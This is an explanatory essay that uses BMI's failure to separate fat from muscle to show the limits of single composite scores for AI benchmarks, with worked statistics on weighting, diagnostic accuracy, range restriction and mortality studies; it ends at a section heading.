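# Single scores and separate measures: what BMI's errors suggest about composite AI benchmarks

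## How a single score combines different quantities

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use it as a quick guide to body fat, but weight includes muscle as well as fat, so a weightlifter and an office worker who never exercises can have the same BMI. People who compare AI models also rely on a single figure, which a public ranking calculates from each model's answers to thousands of questions on many subjects. In both fields, people need to know when the single number is misleading about a particular patient or a model that a company is about to use.

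A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the one that matters is harder to measure. BMI is a proxy for fatness, and a score on exam questions is a proxy for usefulness in a job. A composite score combines several measurements into one number, as a school average does with marks in ten subjects. A profile keeps the measurements separate, like the report card behind the average. In AI, the components of a composite usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the scoring rule usually yields a single number. An index that averages ten benchmarks is therefore usually averaging numbers that each already summarize many results.

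### The weighted sum

The most common composite multiplies each component by a weight and adds the products. With two components the formula is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the component scores and the weights w₁ and w₂ usually add up to 1. Fix S at some value and there is still one equation with two unknowns, so every point along a straight line satisfies it. With equal weights, a score of 50 fits the profiles (50, 50), (60, 40), (90, 10) and any number of others. An index of ten benchmarks leaves nine independent directions in which a model's results can vary without moving the total. Nobody can work back from S to the profile.

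The same equation implies that among cases with equal S, a higher x₁ always comes with a lower x₂. If two models tie on a two-part average, either their scores on both parts are identical or each model scores higher on a different part. The profile of separate scores therefore adds the most information when models tie.

Someone also has to choose the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings, treats all weights as value judgements, including equal weights. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one component offsets a loss in another. If w₁ is twice w₂, a two-point gain on the second component makes up for a one-point loss on the first. The handbook applies five weighting methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five (once in a tie), while Norway's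 rank ranges from fifth to sixteenth.

The higher the correlation between a sum's components, the less information the sum loses about them. Correlation runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they rise in step). If two components have the same spread, equal weights and a correlation of ρ, the sum's correlation with each is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, so someone who sees only the sum loses almost nothing, but it falls to 0.71 when ρ is 0.

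Many AI results are fairly favourable to using a single score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests often agreed about as well as rankings on different reasoning tests did. Such results suggest a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

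### When the lost information matters

Losing this information causes a harmful mistake when two conditions are both met. The first is that the components affect the outcome differently. For example, someone with debts on two credit cards can safely look at just the total if the interest rates are the same, but also needs to know the split if the rates differ.

The problem is worst when a high score on one component tends to come with a low score on another. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others test whether it also refuses harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between the two, with models that do better on the first kind tending to do worse on the second. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it would score 100 on the first kind and 0 on the second, for an average of 50. A model that refuses nothing is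 dangerous, and its scores of 0 and 100 would also average 50.

The second condition is that the decision concerns one individual. A health ministry can track a country's average BMI over ten years even though the data include some muscular people, provided the national mix of muscle and fat stays roughly the same. A doctor advising one patient can't rely on BMI in the same way, because that patient may be one of the muscular people. A hospital choosing one model to draft discharge letters has the same problem as the doctor, while a laboratory tracking the rise in average scores across fifty models is in a position like the ministry's.

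In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo similarly argues that a benchmark score can show researchers which direction leads to better models without certifying that any of them is ready for use. The evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. The old scores were therefore still a good guide to which of two models was better, even though they overstated how accurate the models would be on the new images. A research team that misreads a score wastes one of its own training runs, but when a system is released before it is ready, its users bear the consequences.

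### Compensatory scores and gates

A weighted sum is only one way to combine components. Here are three rules applied to the profiles (90, 10) and (50, 50):

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean is the weighted sum with equal weights. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the first profile's is √(90 × 10) = √900 = 30. The minimum is the lowest component score.

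A compensatory score is a composite in which a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. In the arithmetic mean, each point gained on one component offsets a point lost on another. The geometric mean also compensates, but less. A candidate with 90 on the first of two components needs 10 on the second to score 50 overall under the arithmetic mean, about 28 under the geometric mean and 50 under the minimum.

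The choice of rule also changes which indicators are most worth improving. The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries with four indicators each, one at (21, 1, 1, 1) and the other at (6, 6, 6, 6). Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding one point to a weak indicator raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while adding one point to any indicator raises the second country's by 4%. An extra point on any indicator raises either country's arithmetic mean by the same amount, so under that rule the first country would have no special reason to work on its weak indicators.

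In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that the switch was meant to limit how far success in one dimension could substitute for failure in another. It makes little difference when the three scores are fairly even. For example, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean is 0.525.

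Some weaknesses should not be offset by strengths elsewhere. A driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, however well the candidate parks. This kind of rule is called a gate, and it sets a minimum requirement for one component regardless of the others. With a gate at 40 on the second component, the profile (90, 10) fails, and raising the first score to 100 would not change that.

A gate works differently from the minimum in the table. The minimum gives (50, 50) and (90, 50) the same score, ignoring the 90, whereas with a gate both can pass and then be ranked by their averages. But someone has to choose the threshold. If it is 40, candidates at 39 and 41 fall on opposite sides even though they may hardly differ, and a small measurement error is enough to swap them.

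### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A doctor who sets a cut-off on a score turns it into a test, which can miss people who have a condition and flag people who do not. Suppose 40 of 100 people have the condition and the test sorts the 100 as follows.

| | Test flags | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Does not have it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

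Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 20 of 26, or 77%.

A patient with a test result needs the predictive value, which is how likely the result is to be correct. Sensitivity is how often the test detects the illness in people known to have it. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) makes this point about clinicians, who need predictive values but often get sensitivity and specificity.

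The two kinds of figure can differ widely. If the same test is used in a group where only 10 of 100 people have the condition, it flags 5 of those 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but the positive predictive value drops to 5 in 14, or 36%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that sensitivity and specificity generally stay stable for a given test, while predictive values shift with how common the condition is. Changing the cut-off does not solve the problem, because a laxer one catches more of the people who are ill but also wrongly flags more of those who are healthy.

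### Range restriction

Correlations need similar care, because they depend on which cases are compared. Suppose twelve applicants sit an entrance test and are numbered 1 to 12 from the lowest score to the highest. If all twelve took the course, their final ranks, in the same order, would be 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 8, 5, 7, 10, 12, 9, 11. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.90, so the test predicts final rank well. If the college admits only the top four scorers, their final ranks are 10, 12, 9 and 11, and the correlation with the test among those four is zero.

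This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the comparison includes only cases within a narrow band. The college sees only the students it admitted, so it could easily conclude that its test is worthless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called this way of judging an exam a "time-honoured fallacy". The range can begin to narrow before anyone is selected. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, which deals with British medical schools, points out that applicants have already selected themselves from a wider pool.

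People can make the same error with AI rankings if they conclude from a weak correlation among the ten best models that a score is useless across all models. They make the opposite error if they take a strong correlation across all models as proof that the score can separate the ten best, which are the models most buyers are choosing between.

*BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The scores correlate at about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.68 among 111 models of similar size, from 14 to 35 billion parameters. By the formula given earlier, an average of the two rankings would correlate with each one at 0.87 in the larger group and at only 0.40 in the smaller group.

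Range restriction alone would normally pull a correlation towards zero, so a clearly negative correlation needs further explanation. Model size does not seem to fully explain it. With size held constant across 3,502 models on the full leaderboard, the correlation stays positive, at +0.32, whereas in a hand-picked set of 188 mostly well-known models it is −0.64. Perhaps models become well known by scoring high overall. A well-known model that is weak at mathematics would then tend to be strong at something else, for the same arithmetical reason that models with equal totals can have opposite strengths.

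### Construct validity

All of this assumes that the components measure what they are named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell quick players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The times may be accurate, but they are poor evidence of who is smart.

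In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues, a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute, had 29 experts review 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader cannot easily tell a real lead from chance.

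In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark's creators described their target as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues advise measuring these abilities separately, but accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate. The 61.2% figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

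A single component can also be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy agree more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial model releases.

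## BMI: one ratio for fat and muscle

BMI began as a way to describe how weight varies with height, and became a proxy for fatness only much later. *Body Mass Index* (Nuttall, 2015) traces it to Adolphe Quetelet, a Flemish astronomer and statistician who wanted to describe the "average man". In 1835 he noticed that among young adults, weight divided by height squared (now called BMI) depended less on height than the other ratios he tried.

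Squaring height is a compromise. If tall people were enlarged copies of short people, weight would rise with the cube of height, as volume does. But tall people tend to be narrower for their height, and later researchers found that an exponent of about 1.6 or 1.7 fits best. They settled for 2 because it was close enough and easier to use.

For decades American researchers mostly ignored Quetelet's ratio and relied on tables from the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company. The 1959 edition drew on data from more than 4 million insured adults. The company tried to allow for heavy and light builds by measuring the width of people's elbows, a method nobody validated. In 1972 the physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues criticized these tables, revived Quetelet's ratio for population studies and named it the body mass index. They warned that it was a rather poor guide to a person's percentage of body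 fat.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published BMI categories in 1995. Doctors now call adults underweight if their BMI is below 18.5, normal from 18.5, overweight from 25 and obese from 30. US health authorities had previously set the threshold for overweight at 27.8 for men and 27.3 for women. In 1998 they lowered it to 25, which reclassified millions of Americans as overweight. By then doctors were using BMI to assess individual patients, although Keys had recommended it for studying populations.

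### Splitting the ratio in two

Body weight is the sum of fat mass and fat-free mass, which includes muscle, bone, organs and water. Dividing both parts by height squared gives two indexes that add up to BMI:

BMI = (fat mass + fat-free mass) / height² = fat mass index + fat-free mass index

*National Reference Values of FFMI and FMI Using Body Composition Chart* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) credits VanItallie and colleagues with dividing BMI into a fat-free mass index (FFMI) and a fat mass index (FMI). This makes BMI a weighted sum of the two indices with both weights equal to 1, although it isn't usually calculated that way. A kilogram of muscle therefore raises BMI as much as a kilogram of fat.

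Two men who are both 1.80 metres tall and weigh 81 kilograms each have a BMI of 81 ÷ 1.80² = 25.0, at the bottom of the overweight range, even if one man's body is 14% fat and the other's is 35%.

| | Man with 14% fat | Man with 35% fat |
|---|---|---|
| Fat mass | 11.34 kg | 28.35 kg |
| Fat-free mass | 69.66 kg | 52.65 kg |
| Fat mass index | 3.5 | 8.75 |
| Fat-free mass index | 21.5 | 16.25 |
| BMI | 25.0 | 25.0 |

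The second man carries 17 kilograms more fat and 17 kilograms less of everything else. Neither man is extreme on either measure alone. In a national sample of 10,140 Koreans that Kim and colleagues measured in 2022 and 2023, the middle 90% of men aged 18 to 59 had a fat mass index between 3.0 and 10.8 and a fat-free mass index between 16.0 and 22.2. Both men fall within both ranges. Only their combinations of fat and fat-free mass are unusual, because people who carry more fat usually carry more muscle as well.

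The published figures show roughly how closely the two go together. The variance of a sum (its standard deviation squared) equals the variances of the two parts plus 2r times the product of their standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the parts. Korean men in their forties have standard deviations of 3.7 for BMI, 1.8 for fat-free mass index and 2.3 for fat mass index, so

3.7² = 1.8² + 2.3² + 2r(1.8)(2.3)

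and r is about 0.6. From the same figures, BMI correlates with each of its two parts at about 0.9. Across all men of that age it is therefore a good guide to fat and to muscle. Among men aged 70 to 80, r is only about 0.35, and BMI's correlations with fat mass index and fat-free mass index drop to about 0.86 and 0.77. The inputs are rounded, so these are estimates, but they suggest that the single number loses more information in old age. One likely reason is that some men lose muscle and keep their fat.

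Korean men aged 70 to 80 have a lower average BMI than men in their thirties (23.6 compared with 25.5), almost entirely because they have less fat-free mass. Their average fat-free mass index is 17.3, compared with 19.1 in the younger group, while the fat mass index is nearly the same (6.3 and 6.4). Among women, average BMI is higher in the older group (24.2 compared with 23.0), and nearly all of the difference is fat. Kim and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time, so some of these differences may be between generations.

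They also looked for people with excess fat whose fat-free mass index was lower than that of 95% of adults under 60, a condition they call underlean obesity. Men in this group averaged 30.7% fat at a BMI of only 21.8, and their waists were no bigger than those of men without excess fat. About a third of them were aged 10 to 19, and an adult standard may not suit growing boys. But underlean obesity was also common in old age, affecting 17.4% of the men aged 70 to 80 who had excess fat, and roughly one in ten of all men that age in the sample.

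### How often BMI is wrong about a person

*Accuracy of body mass index in diagnosing obesity* (Romero-Corral, Somers and colleagues, 2008) tested how well a BMI of 30 or more identified adults with excess body fat, defined as more than 25% of body weight in men and more than 35% in women. The data covered 13,601 adults aged 20 to 79 from a national US health survey that ran from 1988 to 1994. The survey used bioelectrical impedance, which passes a weak current through the body and estimates fat-free mass from the resistance.

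| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have excess body fat | 43.9% | 52.3% |
| Have a BMI of 30 or more | 19.1% | 24.7% |
| Sensitivity | 36% | 49% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 99% |

In a group of 100 such men, about 44 have excess fat. The BMI test finds 16 of them, misses 28 and wrongly flags about 3 of the other 56. A man with a BMI above 30 can be fairly sure that he has excess fat, but a BMI below 30 is much weaker evidence that he doesn't, because 40% of the men below the line had excess fat. For women that figure was 46%.

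Romero-Corral and colleagues also looked separately at everyone in their sample with a BMI of 25. Body fat ranged from 13.8% to 35.3% among the 54 men, almost exactly the gap between the two men in the example, and from 26.4% to 42.8% among the 54 women. The extremes are rare, though. In the researchers' chart of the men, the bars for the lowest and highest body fat hold one man each, and more than half of the men are in the two tallest of the eight bars.

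In the Korean figures, which put fat and fat-free mass on the same scale, men's BMI follows the two about equally well. That is a serious weakness in a measure of fatness, but the American comparison makes it look larger than it is. There, men's BMI correlated more strongly with lean mass (0.73) than with body fat percentage (0.65), while the correlations in women were 0.74 and 0.87. The researchers measured lean mass in kilograms but fat as a share of weight. A man who gains fat and muscle in proportion raises his BMI and his lean mass, while his fat percentage stays the same. The formula for estimating lean mass also includes body weight, which creates some of the correlation with BMI.

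### Why a good overall result allows so many errors

The same researchers report an area under the curve of 0.88 (0.82 for men and 0.94 for women), which sounds much better than a sensitivity of 36% or 49%. They plotted the sensitivity of every possible BMI cut-off against the share of people without excess fat whom that cut-off wrongly flagged. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person with excess fat has a higher BMI than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect measure would give 1.

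The area under the curve summarizes performance across all cut-offs, but a clinic uses only one, and 30 is a strict choice. For men, the best cut-off in this survey was 25.8. Compared with 30, it raises sensitivity from 36% to 78% and lowers specificity from 95% to 70%, so it finds most men with excess fat but wrongly flags three in ten men without it. For women, a cut-off of about 25.5 works well, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%. Lowering the cut-off therefore fixes much of the problem for women, but for men it mostly replaces missed cases with false positives.

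The area also gets credit for easy comparisons, such as a man with a BMI of 35 against one with a BMI of 20. Doctors need more help with patients in the middle. Among people with a BMI from 25 to 29.9, Romero-Corral and colleagues found much weaker correlations:

| BMI's correlation with | Everyone | BMI 25 to 29.9 only |
|---|---|---|
| Fat percentage, men | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Lean mass, men | 0.73 | 0.32 |
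| Fat percentage, women | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Lean mass, women | 0.74 | 0.29 |

They concluded that BMI fails to tell fat from lean mass in this range. However, range restriction alone would cause a drop of about this size. The usual formula for predicting it is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among everyone and u is the spread of BMI inside the band divided by its spread among everyone. The men's BMIs had a standard deviation of about 4, judging by the published standard error, and men scattered evenly across the band would have one of about 1.4. That makes u about 0.35, and the formula then predicts correlations of 0.29 with fat percentage and 0.35 with lean mass. The actual values were 0.26 and 0.32.

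People in the overweight band, with BMIs from 25 to just under 30, differ by less than five points. Body fat varies enough among people with the same BMI to hide most of the effect of such small differences. BMI does not suddenly become a worse measure at 25, but a doctor still has only weak evidence that a patient with a BMI of 28 is fatter than one with a BMI of 26.

### Why newer studies disagree about the direction of error

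*Body Mass Index underestimates excess adiposity* (Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Herrera-Amante and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, also using impedance, on 12,604 adults from Quintero in Chile and Guadalajara in Mexico. Their average age was 30. A BMI of 30 or more had a sensitivity of 46.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, close to the American results. The sample's obesity rate was 47.2% by body fat but only 23.5% by BMI.

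The lower BMI cutoff of 25 produced large errors in both directions. Among people below it, 16.2% of the women and 4.6% of the men had excess fat. Among men at or above it, 42.8% did not have excess fat.

An Italian study reached the opposite conclusion about obesity. In *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* (2025), researchers in Verona scanned 1,351 adults using dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose X-ray scan that distinguishes fat from lean tissue and bone. Specialists generally trust DXA more than impedance. Of the 191 people with a BMI of 30 or more, 65 did not have excess fat. Of the 354 in the overweight range, 143 had normal or low fat. The researchers concluded that BMI overstates the rates of underweight, overweight and obesity. They advise caution because most other evidence suggests the opposite and because they recruited people from one region,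 through university mailing lists and online advertisements.

Part of the explanation is that the teams drew the line for excess fat in different places.

| Study | Men under 40 | Women under 40 | Men aged 60 to 79 | Women aged 60 to 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Corral and colleagues | 25% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Kim and colleagues | 25% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues | 25% | 35% | 30% | 42% |
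| *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* | 26% | 39% | 31% | 41% |

The Latin American and Italian teams both credit their body-fat cut-offs to a 2000 paper by Gallagher and colleagues, but their cut-offs for younger women differ by four percentage points. In the Latin American sample, the 466 women with excess fat and a BMI under 25 had an average age under 25 and averaged 37.3% fat, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Most of them would not count as having excess fat under the Italian cut-off of 39%.

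The Italian data also allow a direct test. The researchers sorted people into four levels of fatness, and the level they call "over fat" starts at 21% to 25% for men and 33% to 36% for women, depending on age. These lines are close to the American ones. Counting everyone from that level upwards as having excess fat changes the result completely:

| Where excess fat begins | People who have it | Of these, BMI of 30 or more | Share of the 191 people with a BMI of 30 or more who have it |
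|---|---|---|---|
| Higher line (26–31% for men, 39–41% for women) | 178 | 126 (71%) | 66% |
| Lower line (21–25% for men, 33–36% for women) | 494 | 187 (38%) | 98% |

With the lower cutoff, BMI misses most of the people with excess fat and almost never flags anyone wrongly, as in the United States. The same 1,351 scans can support either conclusion. *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* describes the 66% as the share of people with obesity whom BMI captured, but that share (the sensitivity) is 71%, and the 66% is the positive predictive value.

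The Latin American data help explain the large number of misses. On Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues' regression lines, average body fat at a BMI of 30 is about 40% for women and 29% for men. The average woman already reaches 35% fat at a BMI of 26, and the average man reaches 25% at 27.6. A BMI cutoff of 30 is therefore much stricter than a cutoff of 35% fat for women or 25% for men, and it would miss many people even if everyone of the same sex and BMI had the same percentage of fat.

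Different body-fat cut-offs may also explain why two studies disagree about age. Romero-Corral and colleagues found that BMI performed worst in the elderly, while Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues found that in Chile and Mexico BMI agreed best with body fat after 60. Romero-Corral's team used the same cut-offs at every age. Yáñez-Sepúlveda's team raised theirs by five points for men and seven for women between early adulthood and old age, so older people needed more fat to count as obese. Their result for people over 60 is based on only 209 people.

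But the cut-offs for men in the Latin American and Italian studies differ by only one point, and a large gap remains between their results. About 34% of the Italian men with a BMI of 30 or more did not have excess fat, compared with 10% of the Latin American men in that BMI range. Most of this gap could arise because excess fat was more common in the Latin American study, where it affected 44% of the men, than in the Italian study, where it affected 13% of the whole sample. A test with the Latin American men's sensitivity (53.2%) and specificity (95.5%) has a positive predictive value of 90% when 44% of a group has excess fat, but about 64% when 13% does, which is close to the Italian men's 66%.

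The measuring equipment probably adds to the differences. Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues note that impedance tends to overestimate fat in lean people and underestimate it in fat people. They also measured the Chilean and Mexican participants with different models of the device, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two countries is real.

At the higher body-fat cutoff, BMI's errors in the Italian sample nearly cancel out. BMI missed 52 people with excess fat and wrongly flagged 65 without it, so the obesity rate was 14.1% by BMI and 13.2% by body fat. Some of this agreement arises because Gallagher and colleagues linked their fat ranges to BMI categories. Still, a health ministry could use BMI to estimate this sample's obesity rate to within one percentage point, although a doctor who used it to label individuals would be wrong about 117 of the 1,351 people.

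BMI thus has two faults as a test for excess fat. First, the cut-off of 30 is too high to match the commonly used cut-offs for body fat. This accounts for much of the low sensitivity, and a lower BMI cut-off would fix that part of the problem. Second, people with the same BMI have different amounts of fat, so no cut-off can separate two men who both score 25.0.

### Fat, muscle and survival

These errors matter for a patient's health only if fat and fat-free mass affect it differently. *Muscle mass, BMI, and mortality among adults in the United States* (Abramowitz, Hall and colleagues, 2018) examined 11,687 adults who had DXA scans between 1999 and 2004. Over a median follow-up of 9.3 years, 1,819 died. The researchers classified 14.1% of participants as having low muscle mass, meaning that the lean mass of their arms and legs, divided by height squared, was at least two standard deviations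 below the average for young adults of the same sex.

Their results are hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in one group with that in a reference group. A ratio of 1.5 means the group's death rate is 50% higher than the reference group's. The researchers adjusted the ratios for age, sex, smoking, physical activity and other factors. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| BMI | Everyone | Preserved muscle | Low muscle |
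|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 to 24.9 | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.09 (0.91–1.32) | 1.39 (1.19–1.63) |
| 25 to 29.9 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 1.50 (1.21–1.87) |
| 30 to 40 | 1.18 (0.99–1.40) | 1.23 (1.03–1.47) | 3.17 (1.48–6.77) |

In the column for everyone, overweight people seem to live longer than people of normal weight, a pattern researchers call the obesity paradox. The other two columns suggest that differences in muscle mass explain it. About a third of the people with a normal BMI had low muscle mass, compared with 5.4% of those in the overweight range, which raises the normal group's death rate. Among people with preserved muscle, the data show no clear difference in mortality between normal weight and overweight, while obesity still carries a higher risk.

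The most striking ratio in the table, for people with obesity and low muscle, is also the least reliable. This group made up 0.08% of the sample after weighting, probably ten to twenty people, and their average age was 71. The ratio's confidence interval runs from 1.48 to 6.77. The ratio of 1.50 for overweight people with low muscle is more reliable because it comes from roughly 240 people.

Comparing people within one BMI range cannot easily separate the effects of muscle and fat, because people with less muscle usually have more fat. In the overweight range, participants with low muscle mass averaged 38.7% body fat and the others 33.3%. Either the lower muscle mass or the extra fat could explain the additional deaths.

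Abramowitz and colleagues found some evidence that muscle matters separately from fat. Each extra unit of their muscle index was associated with an 18% lower death rate, and adjusting for waist size barely changed this. Undiagnosed illness could explain the association, since it can both waste muscle and shorten life. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding people who had chronic diseases, had lost weight unintentionally or died early in the study, and the association remained. They acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove that more muscle makes people live longer.

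Other researchers have found a similar link. *Low lean mass and all-cause mortality risk*, which pools 11 studies of middle-aged and older people, found a 30% higher risk of death in those with low lean mass than in those with normal lean mass. Results varied a great deal between studies. The risk was about 40% higher in people aged 45 to 75, but only 8% higher from 75 to 85, a difference that could be due to chance.

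A larger study, *Predicted lean body mass, fat mass* (2018), looked at fat and lean mass together. It followed 38,006 male health professionals in the United States for an average of 21.4 years, during which 12,356 died. The researchers estimated each man's fat and lean mass from his body measurements rather than from scans, using equations they had developed from national survey data. How well they separated fat from muscle therefore depends on those equations.

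In that study, the death rate followed a J-shaped curve as BMI rose, with a small increase at the low end and a larger one at the high end. With fat and lean mass in the same model, the risk was roughly flat up to about 21 kilograms of fat and then climbed. Men in the top fifth for fat had a death rate 35% higher than men in the bottom fifth. The curve for lean mass was U-shaped, with the risk falling up to about 56 kilograms and then rising. Men in the middle three fifths for lean mass had death rates 8% to 10% lower than men in the bottom fifth.

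This supports the idea that the BMI curve is J-shaped because it is the sum of two different curves. Thin men would then die sooner because they lack muscle, and heavy men because they have too much fat. It does not support the idea that more muscle is always better, since the risk rose again at high levels of muscle.

Khan, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Adiposity Markers and Mortality*, found that death rates followed a J-shaped curve for fat alone as well as for BMI. They studied 387,672 adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, measuring fat by impedance and leaving out people who already had heart disease, cancer or lung disease. The death rate was lowest at a BMI of 24.9 and at a fat mass index of 6.15, and people with very little fat died at a higher rate than people with a moderate amount. If too little muscle explained the J-shape, the risk might be expected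 to rise steadily with fat.

Fat mass index, which removes fat-free mass from BMI, predicted death only slightly better than BMI did. The death rate rose by 14% for each standard deviation increase in BMI and by 15% for fat mass index. The difference was substantial in men (16% for BMI and 23% for fat mass index) but very small in women (13% and 14%). This fits the American finding that BMI is a better guide to body fat in women than in men, so women's BMI would need less correction.

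The British and American results can both be right, because the two teams made different comparisons. *Predicted lean body mass, fat mass* compared men with different amounts of fat but the same lean mass. Khan and colleagues did not hold lean mass constant. People with little fat tend to have little muscle too, so some of the danger at the low end of their fat curve could come from a lack of muscle. Very low fat could also be harmful in itself, or be a sign of undiagnosed illness. The British data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

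Khan and colleagues also used genetic variants that predispose people to a higher BMI or more fat. People receive these variants at conception, so later illness cannot change them, which makes the comparison better evidence of cause and effect. Each standard deviation of genetically predicted fat mass index raised the odds of death by 45%, compared with 29% for BMI. This suggests fat does more harm than the BMI figure indicates. The estimates are based on a straight-line relationship between each measure and risk, although the observed curves bend, and everyone in the analysis was White British.

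The distribution of fat seems to matter more than the amount of fat or fat-free mass. In the observational results, the ratio of waist to hip circumference was the strongest predictor of death. The death rate rose steadily with the ratio, by 41% for each standard deviation, and was not elevated at the low end. Splitting BMI into fat and fat-free mass doesn't show where on the body the fat is.

Taken together, the studies show that high body fat and low muscle mass are each linked to earlier death. There is much weaker evidence that the leanest people have the lowest risk of early death, or that muscle beyond an ordinary amount adds further protection.

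The two men with a BMI of 25.0 are very close to 24.9, where risk was lowest in the British data, so BMI alone would put both at the lowest risk. But the man with 35% fat carries 28 kilograms of it, more than the 21 kilograms at which risk began to climb among the American health professionals. His fat-free mass of 53 kilograms is also below the 56 kilograms at which their risk from low lean mass levelled out. The man with 14% fat avoids both dangers, but his 70 kilograms of fat-free mass are well into the range where the Americans' risk rose again, and his fat mass index of 3.5 is below the level where risk was lowest in the British data. He is probably the healthier of the two, but these studies don't show that he would be better off with even less fat or more muscle.

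## What medicine uses alongside BMI, and what it costs

A doctor who wants to tell apart two patients with the same BMI has to take another measurement, usually a DXA scan, bioelectrical impedance or waist circumference.

| Method | What it captures | Cost | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXA scan | Amounts of fat, lean tissue and bone | Specialized equipment, and sometimes a bill for the patient | May overestimate total fat and underestimate abdominal fat |
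| Bioelectrical impedance | Fat-free mass, estimated from the body's resistance to a weak current | From about $300 for a home device to thousands of dollars for a professional one | Less accurate than DXA |
| Waist measures | Size of the abdomen, a rough guide to the fat inside it | A tape measure and a little time | Results vary with the position of the tape, the patient's breathing and the person measuring |

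White (2025), in *Is Body Mass Index on Its Way Out?*, calls DXA the preferred standard for measuring body fat percentage but says doctors have no standard thresholds for a healthy percentage. The choice of threshold can affect a diagnosis as much as the choice of method. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Body Mass Index, Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis, and Waist-to-Hip Ratio* compared three methods on about 400 people in Saudi Arabia and found obesity in 86.0% of them by DXA, 62.9% by impedance and 24.8% by BMI. Among those with a BMI of 24.9 or less, 65.1% had obesity by body fat percentage but only 1.4% by fat mass index.

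Even measuring patients with a tape is harder than it sounds. In PBS's *Obesity won't be solely defined by BMI under new plan*, obesity specialist Katherine Saunders points out that measurement protocols differ, many doctors aren't trained in them, and standard medical tapes are too short for many patients with obesity.

Waist measures are also no better than BMI at identifying people with high total body fat. *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity* (Lin, Tandar and colleagues, 2026) checked these measures against DXA scans of 10,747 American adults under 60. The area under the curve was 0.876 for BMI, 0.882 for waist circumference and 0.887 for waist-to-height ratio. It was only 0.715 for waist-to-hip ratio, although that was the strongest predictor of death in the British data. The reason to measure a waist is to learn where the fat is. White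 notes that a large waist goes with a higher risk of cardiovascular disease whatever the BMI.

### From a recommendation to a procedure

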